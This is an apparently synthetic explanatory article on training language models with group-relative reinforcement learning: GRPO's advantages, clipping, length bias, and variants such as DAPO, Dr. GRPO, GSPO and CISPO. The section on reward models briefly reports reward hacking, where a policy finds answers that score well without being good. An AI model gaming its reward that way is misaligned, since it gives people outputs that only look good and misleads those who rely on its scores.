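# Training language models by comparing several sampled answers to the same prompt

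## Background: learning from scored answers

Group-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model answers a prompt several times, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an update makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in February 2024. It spread widely after January 2025, when DeepSeek described how it used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

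The method needs answers that differ in quality and a scorer that can tell them apart. It is harder to say whether training makes those distinctions sharper, partly because this could mean a change in the scorer, in the model's answers, or in the model's own ability to judge an answer.

### Why one prompt yields many answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

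$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) starts from this product and treats a language model as a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. The action here is an answer, so the policy is the model, seen as a probability distribution over the answers it might give.

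Software produces an answer by drawing one token at a time at random, according to these probabilities. If an answer has 100 tokens and each had probability 0.9 when it was drawn, the probability of that exact answer is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. So even when each token is likely, the model will seldom produce the same text twice. Many of the answers differ only in wording, but some diverge at an early token and reach a different result.

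A setting called temperature controls how much the sampled answers vary. The model's raw token scores are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 concentrates sampling on the likeliest tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports sampling 16 answers per question at temperature 1 in the main reasoning runs. The researchers lowered the temperature to 0.7 for a later stage because higher values made the text incoherent.

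### Verifiers, reward models and judges

The number that a scorer gives an answer is the answer's *reward*. Three kinds of scorer are in use.

A *verifier* is a program that checks correctness. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the model put its final result in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known result; for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Training on scores from a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is limited to questions whose answers a program can check. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, reports that multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and requests for proofs were removed from one large mathematics dataset. Questions in another were rewritten so that every answer was a whole number, which makes checking errors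 less likely.

A *reward model* is a network trained on human preferences to score answers. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked hired labellers to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. They then fitted the network so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. The fit depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The resulting models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose rankings they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. These accuracies are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

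The remaining kind is a *judge model*, a language model asked to grade answers. The survey of replications describes a set of 638,000 college-level exam questions with free-form reference answers. No simple rule can decide whether an answer matches the reference, so a language model checks it during training. DeepSeek used a judge indirectly, to produce training data for a reward model of helpfulness. Its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, and the pairs with a clear enough verdict became 66,000 training examples.

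DeepSeek's researchers did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had observed that these models are open to *reward hacking* in long training runs: the policy finds answers that score well without being good. They added preference scores for general requests only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. According to another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reason for this order is that early reasoning skills are fragile; rule-based rewards can build them up safely, and a learned scorer becomes usable only once they are solid.

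### From a reward to a direction

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average over all possible answers, weighted by how likely the model is to give each:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises $J$ fastest. Nobody can compute it by going through every possible answer. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, and putting this into the sum turns it into an average over answers that the model itself produces:

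$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

We can estimate this kind of average by sampling. We draw an answer, score it, and change the parameters to raise the answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward. This is the simplest form of the *policy gradient*. Lambert derives the general version the same way in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

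The reward only multiplies the update, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number, including a compiler. Every token in an answer gets the same multiplier, because the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an answer contains a mistake but still reaches the right result, the update makes the mistake more likely too.

### What a baseline does

The simple rule is correct on average but very noisy in any single draw. For example, suppose a model with one parameter answers a single prompt either right or wrong, each with probability 0.5. In the usual parametrisation, the derivative of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. The scorer gives a reward of 11 to the right answer and 10 to the wrong one. A *baseline* is a number subtracted from every reward before the update. In this example it is 10.5,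 the average reward.

| Answer drawn | Score | Push on the parameter, no baseline | Push with baseline 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 11 | 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5.0 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25 |
| Average | | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Both columns average +0.25, toward the right answer. Without the baseline, however, a single draw moves the parameter by 5 or more in either direction, and it takes about 440 draws for the standard error of their average to fall to 0.25. With the baseline, every draw gives exactly +0.25. The noise vanishes completely only because the example has two equally likely answers; in realistic cases, a baseline just reduces it. Scores of 10 and 11 are plausible because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

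Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from the reward does not change the average update, because the subtracted term is $b \sum_y \pi \, \nabla \log \pi = b \, \nabla \sum_y \pi$, which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1. This argument requires that $b$ not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. The reward minus the baseline is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an answer with a decent score can still lose probability if the model usually does better on that prompt.

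A natural baseline is therefore the model's expected reward on that prompt, which is high for an easy question and low for a hard one. Much of the field's history consists of finding ways to estimate it.

### From REINFORCE to GRPO

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the update with a baseline, called it REINFORCE, and proved that its average direction is correct. Williams considered a running average of past rewards as one possible baseline, but acknowledged that his analysis gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another.

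The first language-model work used a later and heavier method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). To prevent excessively large updates, PPO uses *clipping*, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set range around its old value. As used in language-model research, PPO gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the expected reward. Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to the language model GPT-2 in 2019, with a reward model fitted to human choices. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with GPT-3 in 2022 and started the critic from the reward model's weights.

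In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), Kool, van Hoof and Welling described a baseline that doesn't require training a separate critic network. Several answers are sampled for the same input, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. This average does not depend on the answer in question, so it meets Williams's condition. They tested the method on finding short tours through 20 cities, not on chatbots.

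Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought this leave-one-out baseline to training from human feedback in February 2024. They had three reasons for dropping PPO:

- PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of it, the critic and the reward model.
- The wild updates that PPO guards against are rare when training starts from a capable pretrained model, whose probability already sits on a few tokens at each step. In their runs clipping took effect less than 5% of the time.
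- The reward arrives only for the complete answer, so one may as well treat the answer as a single action instead of valuing each partial text.

"For free" did need a qualification, as Ahmadian and colleagues noted: the additional answers take time to generate.

The same month, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, for partly the same reasons. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. They added that reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question, which suits GRPO because it makes the same kind of comparison. GRPO kept PPO's clipping, drew 64 answers per question, used the whole group's average score as the baseline, and rescaled the result by the group's spread.

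The group average includes the answer's own reward, which breaks Williams's condition. The effect is small because, by an identity Lambert gives, the leave-one-out advantage is $K/(K-1)$ times the difference between the answer's reward and the average of all $K$ rewards. Before any rescaling by the spread of the rewards, the two methods' steps therefore differ only in length. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful answer has an advantage of 1 under leave-one-out and 0.75 under the group average, and the other three advantages also shrink by a quarter.

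DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous in January 2025. Its researchers replaced the reward model with a verifier. During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained without human demonstrations, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. By May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* listed fifteen open replications, of which five used unmodified GRPO, three used PPO, and seven used newer variants. *Reasoning Curriculum*, a training study from October 2025, attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to DeepSeek-R1's success.

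Later accounts tend to conflate the two DeepSeek papers. The survey of replications credits GRPO to the 2025 paper, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that needs no reward model. The reasoning runs of DeepSeek-R1 did not use one, but Shao and colleagues did train one, and the algorithm works the same way wherever the scores come from.

### Measuring success and drift

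*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each answer to every question is independently correct with probability 0.1, all 16 answers are wrong with probability $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$, so pass@16 is about 81%. Pass@16 also depends on how the correct answers are spread across questions. A model that always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the rest has the same pass@1 of 10%, but its pass@16 is still 10%. Pass@k at large $k$ is called *coverage* because it measures the share of questions the model can solve given enough tries. It leaves out the problem of picking out the correct answer afterwards, which best-of-n sampling tries to solve by returning the answer a scorer rates highest.

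The usual measure of how far training has moved a model is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from a reference model, normally the model before training. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained model, computes how many times more likely each answer is under the trained model than under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over 16 answers and the trained model spreads it evenly over 8 of them, each of those 8 is twice as likely as before, and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

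Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the reward. The penalty kept the policy's answers varied, coherent, and within the range of texts that the reward model could score meaningfully. This last protection matters less when a program checks the results, and Lambert notes that penalties have become less common with verifiable rewards and that many projects turn them off. DeepSeek kept a small penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

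### Three places where a distinction can sharpen

Updating the policy does not make the scorer rank answers more accurately. A verifier, for example, is the same program at the end of training as at the start. Scorers that improve during training do so through a separate step. Shao and colleagues tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of older data, and Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons as the policy changed. Human judgement limits how much a scorer can improve this way. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked for comparisons instead. Even then, when they chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

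The update acts directly on the model's output probabilities. Here, a sharper distinction means that better answers get a larger share of the probability, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gain on AIME is strong evidence of this. The model may have moved probability onto correct solutions it could already produce occasionally, which researchers usually call *sharpening*, or it may have learned to produce solutions it couldn't produce before. Pass@1 rises in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring coverage.

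Researchers test whether a model can tell if an answer is right by showing it the answer and asking for a grade or a level of confidence. They look for *calibration*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and for *discrimination*, meaning that right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. The reward in DeepSeek's reasoning runs depended on the final result and the format, not on whether the model had assessed its work correctly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still began to write more checks into its answers, and its use of the word "wait" before going back over a step rose suddenly. The model may have become better at sensing where an error lies, or it may have learned a habit of rechecking that helps whether or not it can tell which steps need it. Higher accuracy isn't enough to show which explanation is correct, because a model can be right far more often than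 before and still be just as confident when it is wrong.

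## From a group of scores to a change in the model

GRPO turns one group's scores into an update through a fixed series of operations, and most later variants change only one or two of them. In the version that Shao and colleagues published, a training step goes like this:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model, called the *old policy*, and sample $G$ answers from it for each prompt.
2. Score every answer.
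3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Give every token of an answer that same advantage.
5. For every token, divide its probability under the model in training by its probability under the old policy, and clip the result.
6. Subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model (optional).
7. Adjust the parameters to raise the total, once or several times on the same answers, then start again with fresh ones.

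Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times, and a verifier gives 1 to the only correct answer and 0 to the other seven. The mean is 0.125. When $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation works out at $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is $\sqrt{7}/8 \approx 0.331$ here. The correct answer's advantage is therefore $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each wrong answer's is $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. The seven negative advantages add up to −2.65, so the single success carries as much weight as all the failures together. (Software can give slightly different numbers. Lambert's sample code calls a function that by default divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation, and the advantages become +2.47 and −0.35.)

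If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every score equals the mean and each advantage is zero divided by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so the result is zero. The scores of such a group therefore have no effect on the parameters, and only the drift penalty, if there is one, still changes them. Some variants discard these groups.

### The full objective

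The quantity that the update raises is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The parameters of the model in training |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | Average over prompts $x$ and over groups of answers from the old policy |
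| $G$ | Number of answers in the group |
| $y_i$, $\lvert y_i\rvert$ | The $i$-th answer and its length in tokens |
| $A_i$ | Its advantage, $(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar r$ the group's mean score and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation |
| $\rho_{i,t}$ | Probability ratio of token $t$: $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$ |
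| $\mathrm{clip}$, $\varepsilon$ | Replaces a ratio outside $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range; $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2 |
| $D_{i,t}$, $\beta$ | Estimated drift from the reference model at token $t$, and the weight of that penalty |

The old policy and the reference model are different things. The old policy changes with every round of sampling, while the reference model stays fixed for much longer.

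Shao and colleagues estimated the drift with $D = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model being trained. $D$ is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The penalty is 0.19 if training has doubled a token's probability ($u = 0.5$) and 0.31 if training has halved it ($u = 2$). Earlier work with PPO subtracted the penalty from the reward, but this would have complicated the advantages, so Shao and colleagues moved it into the objective, with $\beta$ set to 0.04. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained with a verifier and dropped the penalty, which also saves the memory needed for a reference model.

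### What clipping stops

At the first update on a batch, the model in training is identical to the old policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient of $\rho_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so when the ratio is 1, the step is REINFORCE with a group baseline and some rescaling. From the second update on the same answers, the ratios can differ from 1 and affect the step.

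With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a correct answer stops contributing to the gradient once earlier updates have raised its probability by more than 20%, because the minimum in the objective then selects the clipped term, which is constant. A token from a wrong answer stops contributing once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Clipping only removes the token's contribution to the gradient, so it doesn't reverse a change that has gone too far. It doesn't apply when a token's probability has moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. If a token from a correct answer has become less likely, perhaps as a side effect of changes made for other answers, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the objective still pushes the token's probability up.

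How much clipping matters depends on how many updates a project makes from each batch of answers. Shao and colleagues made one update per round of sampling, so the clipping in their formula never took effect in their training. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) assumes the same setting and leaves clipping out of its theoretical analysis. According to Lambert, the open Tülu 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters got four updates per batch, the 405-billion-parameter model got only one to keep training stable, and DAPO uses sixteen.

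DAPO, a modified version of GRPO (Yu and colleagues, 2025), sets the lower and upper limits separately and raises the upper one, among other changes. Lambert lists the limits as 0.8 and 1.28. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can only rise to about 0.012 before it stops contributing to the update. A token with probability 0.9 never reaches its limit, since that would be 1.08. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens, including any that made an unusual correct answer possible. If a rare token reached its limit in ten batches in a row, its probability would grow about 12-fold with a limit of 1.28 and 6-fold with a limit of 1.2.

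*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which uses DAPO as its baseline, describes the change as a way to mitigate *entropy collapse*, in which the next-token probabilities become so concentrated that sampled answers hardly differ. Collapse is especially harmful here because the method learns from differences within a group. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that DAPO reaches higher accuracy than GRPO, but that comparison tests all of DAPO's changes together.

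### Leaving one answer out

The identity that links GRPO's baseline to the leave-one-out baseline (the method known as RLOO) takes one line to derive. The other $G-1$ scores add up to $G\bar r - r_i$, so the leave-one-out advantage is

$$r_i-\frac{G\bar r-r_i}{G-1}=\frac{(G-1)\,r_i-G\bar r+r_i}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

In the eight-answer example, the correct answer gets $\tfrac{8}{7}\times 0.875 = 1$ and each wrong one gets $-\tfrac{1}{7}$.

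Before the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's step is therefore seven eighths as long with eight answers and half as long with two. Changing the learning rate corrects for this as long as every prompt has the same number of answers. It can't correct for the division by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt.

### Two answers, and the comparison with preference training

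With right-or-wrong scores and no drift penalty, the GRPO objective has a simpler form, which *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\sigma\,(\bar\rho^{+}-\bar\rho^{-})\,\big]$$

Here $\bar\rho^{+}$ is the average clipped ratio of the correct answers, $\bar\rho^{-}$ is the same average for the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. A step widens the gap between the two averages, which moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

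*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this form with the smallest possible group, two answers. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the mean and standard deviation of their scores are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the answers score the same, both advantages are 0 and the pair has no effect on the model. On the usual view of GRPO, this method should fail, because a mean over two answers is a very poor estimate of how well the model usually does on a prompt. Wu and colleagues argue instead that the group's main purpose is to supply right and wrong answers to contrast.

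Their statistical argument is that a right and a wrong answer come from the same model and the same prompt, so the answers' gradients should be correlated, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of the shared noise. They prove that the difference is less noisy than the right answer's gradient alone if the correlation is high enough. If the two gradients are equally noisy, the correlation must be at least one half, because GRPO subtracts the wrong answer's gradient at full weight.

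The noise in the baseline also averages out over many pairs. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. A correct answer is paired with a wrong one with probability $1-p$ and then has an advantage of +1, so its average advantage is $1-p$. A wrong answer's average advantage is $-p$. A perfect baseline would give the same advantages, without any division by the spread.

In their experiments, training with groups of two answers achieved 98.1% of the average performance of training with groups of sixteen, using 12.5% of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the MATH dataset, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 31.8% to 69.3% with two answers and to 70.2% with sixteen. Training took 2.05 hours with two answers and 8.53 hours with sixteen. Some individual results differed more. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek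 model had a pass@32 of 46.8% on the AIME 2025 competition after training with two answers, against 56.4% with sixteen. But AIME has only 30 problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same data scored almost five points higher with two answers than with sixteen.

Groups of two answers may work poorly on hard questions, because two tries will seldom include a success. Wu and colleagues argue that over a training run, many small groups contain at least as many successes as a few large ones if the total number of answers is the same. Their main experiments don't test this, because the two-answer runs drew only an eighth as many answers as the runs with larger groups.

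The paper's subtitle says that GRPO "is secretly DPO". Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method from 2023 that trains on a fixed collection of answer pairs, in each of which someone has marked the better answer $y^+$ and the worse answer $y^-$. It minimises

$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

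where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to the gap. Both methods raise one answer relative to another, and both fit the definition of a contrastive loss in *It Takes Two*. That definition is very broad, however. It covers any loss whose gradient raises the tokens of positive examples and lowers those of negative ones, with whatever coefficients one likes. As *ReNCE* (2026) objects, this doesn't by itself specify a concrete objective.

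The coefficients do differ. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers, whereas GRPO with two answers always assigns advantages of +1 and −1 when one is right and the other wrong. In larger groups, GRPO's advantages also depend on the other answers sampled. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with two answers whose rewards are 1.0 and 0.6. In a group of their own, their advantages differ by 2, but adding two more answers with rewards 0.3 and −0.2 shrinks that difference to about 0.9. DPO's weight on a pair depends on that pair and the prompt, not on the model's other answers. It is therefore fair to call GRPO a contrastive method that makes its own pairs, but not to say that it is DPO.

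### How the update spreads over an answer's tokens

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in the objective averages over an answer's tokens, so every answer has the same total weight regardless of length. The push on each token therefore shrinks as the answer gets longer. A wrong answer of 200 tokens with advantage −0.38 gives each token a push of −0.0019, while one of 2,000 tokens with the same advantage gives each token a tenth of that. Long wrong answers are thus penalized less per token than short ones, and short correct answers are reinforced more per token than long ones.

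Liu and colleagues called this the length bias and suspected that it contributed to the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training. Many people had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. To see how much the formula contributed, they removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO.

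In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this runaway growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. The same contrast appeared in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had extra training on mathematical text. Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from removing the division by length, although only that division has an obvious link to longer wrong answers.

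*RL in Name Only?* (2025) used a simpler training method and found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers, as the length bias predicts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones, both with and without the correction by Liu and colleagues. The performance trends were the same either way, so the bias doesn't explain all the differences between the two kinds of example.

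The bias is also older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's published objective doesn't. They guess that programmers carried the practice over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length, so the division is harmless.

DAPO fixes this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. The comparison of the three rules below uses a group with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 400, and sets Dr. GRPO's constant to a generation limit of 1,000 tokens. The weights have not yet been multiplied by the advantage.

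| Rule | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Long answer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the answer's own length (GRPO) | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 50% |
| Divide by the group's total tokens (DAPO) | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 80% |
| Divide by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 80% |

A higher learning rate is enough to offset the smaller numbers in the last row. DAPO and Dr. GRPO give tokens the same relative weights within a group but not across groups, because DAPO divides by a larger number when a prompt's answers are long, while Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every prompt.

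DAPO's rule gives every token the same weight, and its stated purpose is stability. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts*, this equal weighting prevents an unhealthy rise in entropy. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* notes that DAPO's rule has become the standard GRPO loss in common software such as the TRL library, so experiments labelled "GRPO" may well use it. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes all these rules as heuristics that cannot adapt to different tasks, and makes the token weighting learnable instead.

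All of them still give every token in an answer the same advantage. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately. They normalised the step scores across the group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for all steps ending at or after it, so a token followed by good steps could get more credit than one followed by bad steps. This requires a scorer that can grade unfinished answers.

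### Ratios for reused answers

Projects reuse answers because sampling is slow. Reasoning models may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and if training waits for the slowest answer in a batch, most of the hardware sits idle. Many systems therefore sample continuously on one set of machines and train on another, so the trainer receives answers from a slightly older version of the model.

The probability ratio is meant to correct for this. It comes from *importance sampling*, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. Strictly, the weight should be the ratio for the whole answer, which is the product of its token ratios. But if each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, that product is about 21,000. GRPO instead weights each token by its own ratio, which gives a biased estimate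 but works acceptably when the two models are close.

Token ratios cause trouble of their own in long answers and in *mixture-of-experts* models, which route each token through only a part of the network. As Lambert explains, one token with an extreme ratio can dominate an update, and clipping may silence scattered tokens throughout an answer. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaces them with one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

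$$s_i=\big(\rho_{i,1}\,\rho_{i,2}\cdots\rho_{i,|y_i|}\big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

In the example with 1,000 tokens, $s_i$ is 1.01. The rationale for using a whole-answer weight is that the scorer grades complete answers, so the correction should also apply to complete answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls such a weight "naturally compatible with sequence-level rewards."

Clipping now keeps or drops an answer as a whole. Since $s_i$ is an average, it stays very close to 1, so the limits have to be narrow; Lambert lists 0.9997 and 1.0004. For a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit takes effect once the probability of the whole answer has risen by about half, while for one of 10,000 tokens the probability must reach about 55 times its starting value.

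Zheng and colleagues report that the method is more stable, more efficient and performs better than GRPO, especially for mixture-of-experts models, and say it contributed to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Whole-answer ratios could also make it unnecessary to recompute the old probabilities in the training software. Projects usually do this because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Whole-answer ratios are less sensitive to these differences.

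*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO's shared ratio obscures differences between tokens and that its conservative clipping limits can slow learning. The first problem is smaller than it sounds, because the tokens in a GRPO answer already share an advantage and differ only in their ratios. The gradient that *HISPO* (2026) derives for GSPO still divides by answer length, so switching to whole-answer ratios doesn't remove the bias that Liu and colleagues found.

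Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO), which the company MiniMax introduced with its MiniMax-M1 model in 2025, addresses a different failure. Suppose a rare token begins a crucial step in a correct answer, and the first update raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.013. Its ratio is 1.3, above the usual limit of 1.2, so GRPO ignores it for as long as the ratio stays there. CISPO keeps the token and limits only its weight. Each token contributes

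$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\;A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Here the clipped ratio is treated as a constant, so a ratio beyond the limit is set to the limit and clipping never makes the gradient zero. The drawbacks are that the estimate is somewhat biased and that tokens keep contributing to the update even after their probabilities have moved far enough. Lambert cautions that CISPO and GSPO both come from organisations training very large mixture-of-experts models, and that their benefits in smaller academic experiments are less well studied.

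*Truncated importance sampling* corrects for the mismatch between sampling and training software by multiplying each token's loss by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, capped at a constant such as 2. For the same mismatch, Lambert also describes *score centering*, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged because $\sum\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ is zero, but this applies only when the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose gradient is taken. Otherwise, even a constant advantage pushes the parameters in some direction. Score centering estimates this push at each token and subtracts it. Lambert writes that many leading labs have quietly reported using score centering.

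### An argument that stale answers are legitimate

All these corrections are based on the assumption that the update is strictly valid only for fresh answers. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. (*Off-policy* means learning from answers that some other policy produced.) They derive a version of the update that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they do so without specifying which policy produced the answers.

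They start by asking what the best next model would be if it had to pay a price, $\tau$ times the KL divergence, for moving away from the current model $\pi_t$. The known solution multiplies the probability of every answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. It follows that for any two answers,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{r_1-r_2}{\tau}$$

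The better answer should gain on the worse one in proportion to the difference in their scores. Next, they define a loss that adds up the squared violations of this condition over all pairs in the group, and take a single gradient step from $\pi_t$. At that starting point both logarithms are zero, so each pair contributes a push proportional to

$$(r_i-r_j)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j\mid x)\big)$$

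Adding up the differences between answer $i$ and all its partners gives $\sum_j (r_i-r_j) = G(r_i-\bar r)$. This is the group-relative update again, with the group mean coming from the sum of pairwise differences. The condition has to hold for every pair of answers, so it doesn't matter which model wrote them.

Yao and colleagues use a small counterexample to show that a valid derivation doesn't guarantee a good result. Three possible actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the training data, so the average reward is 0.58. Multiplying each action's advantage by its frequency gives pushes of −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second-best action gains fastest because it is common in the data. Since the data are fixed, these pushes never change, and the model converges on that action. If the model were trained on fresh samples instead, the average reward would rise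 as it improved, and the second-best action's advantage would eventually turn negative.

The training method must therefore limit the update or rebalance the data. Yao and colleagues argue that in GRPO, clipping limits the update and the importance weights contribute little. They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using answers of varying staleness. Removing the importance weights while keeping the clipping made almost no difference. Plain REINFORCE, which has neither, collapsed. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without instability, except in a stress test where all the answers came from the initial model. Preliminary results suggested that GSPO's whole-answer weights may also be unnecessary.

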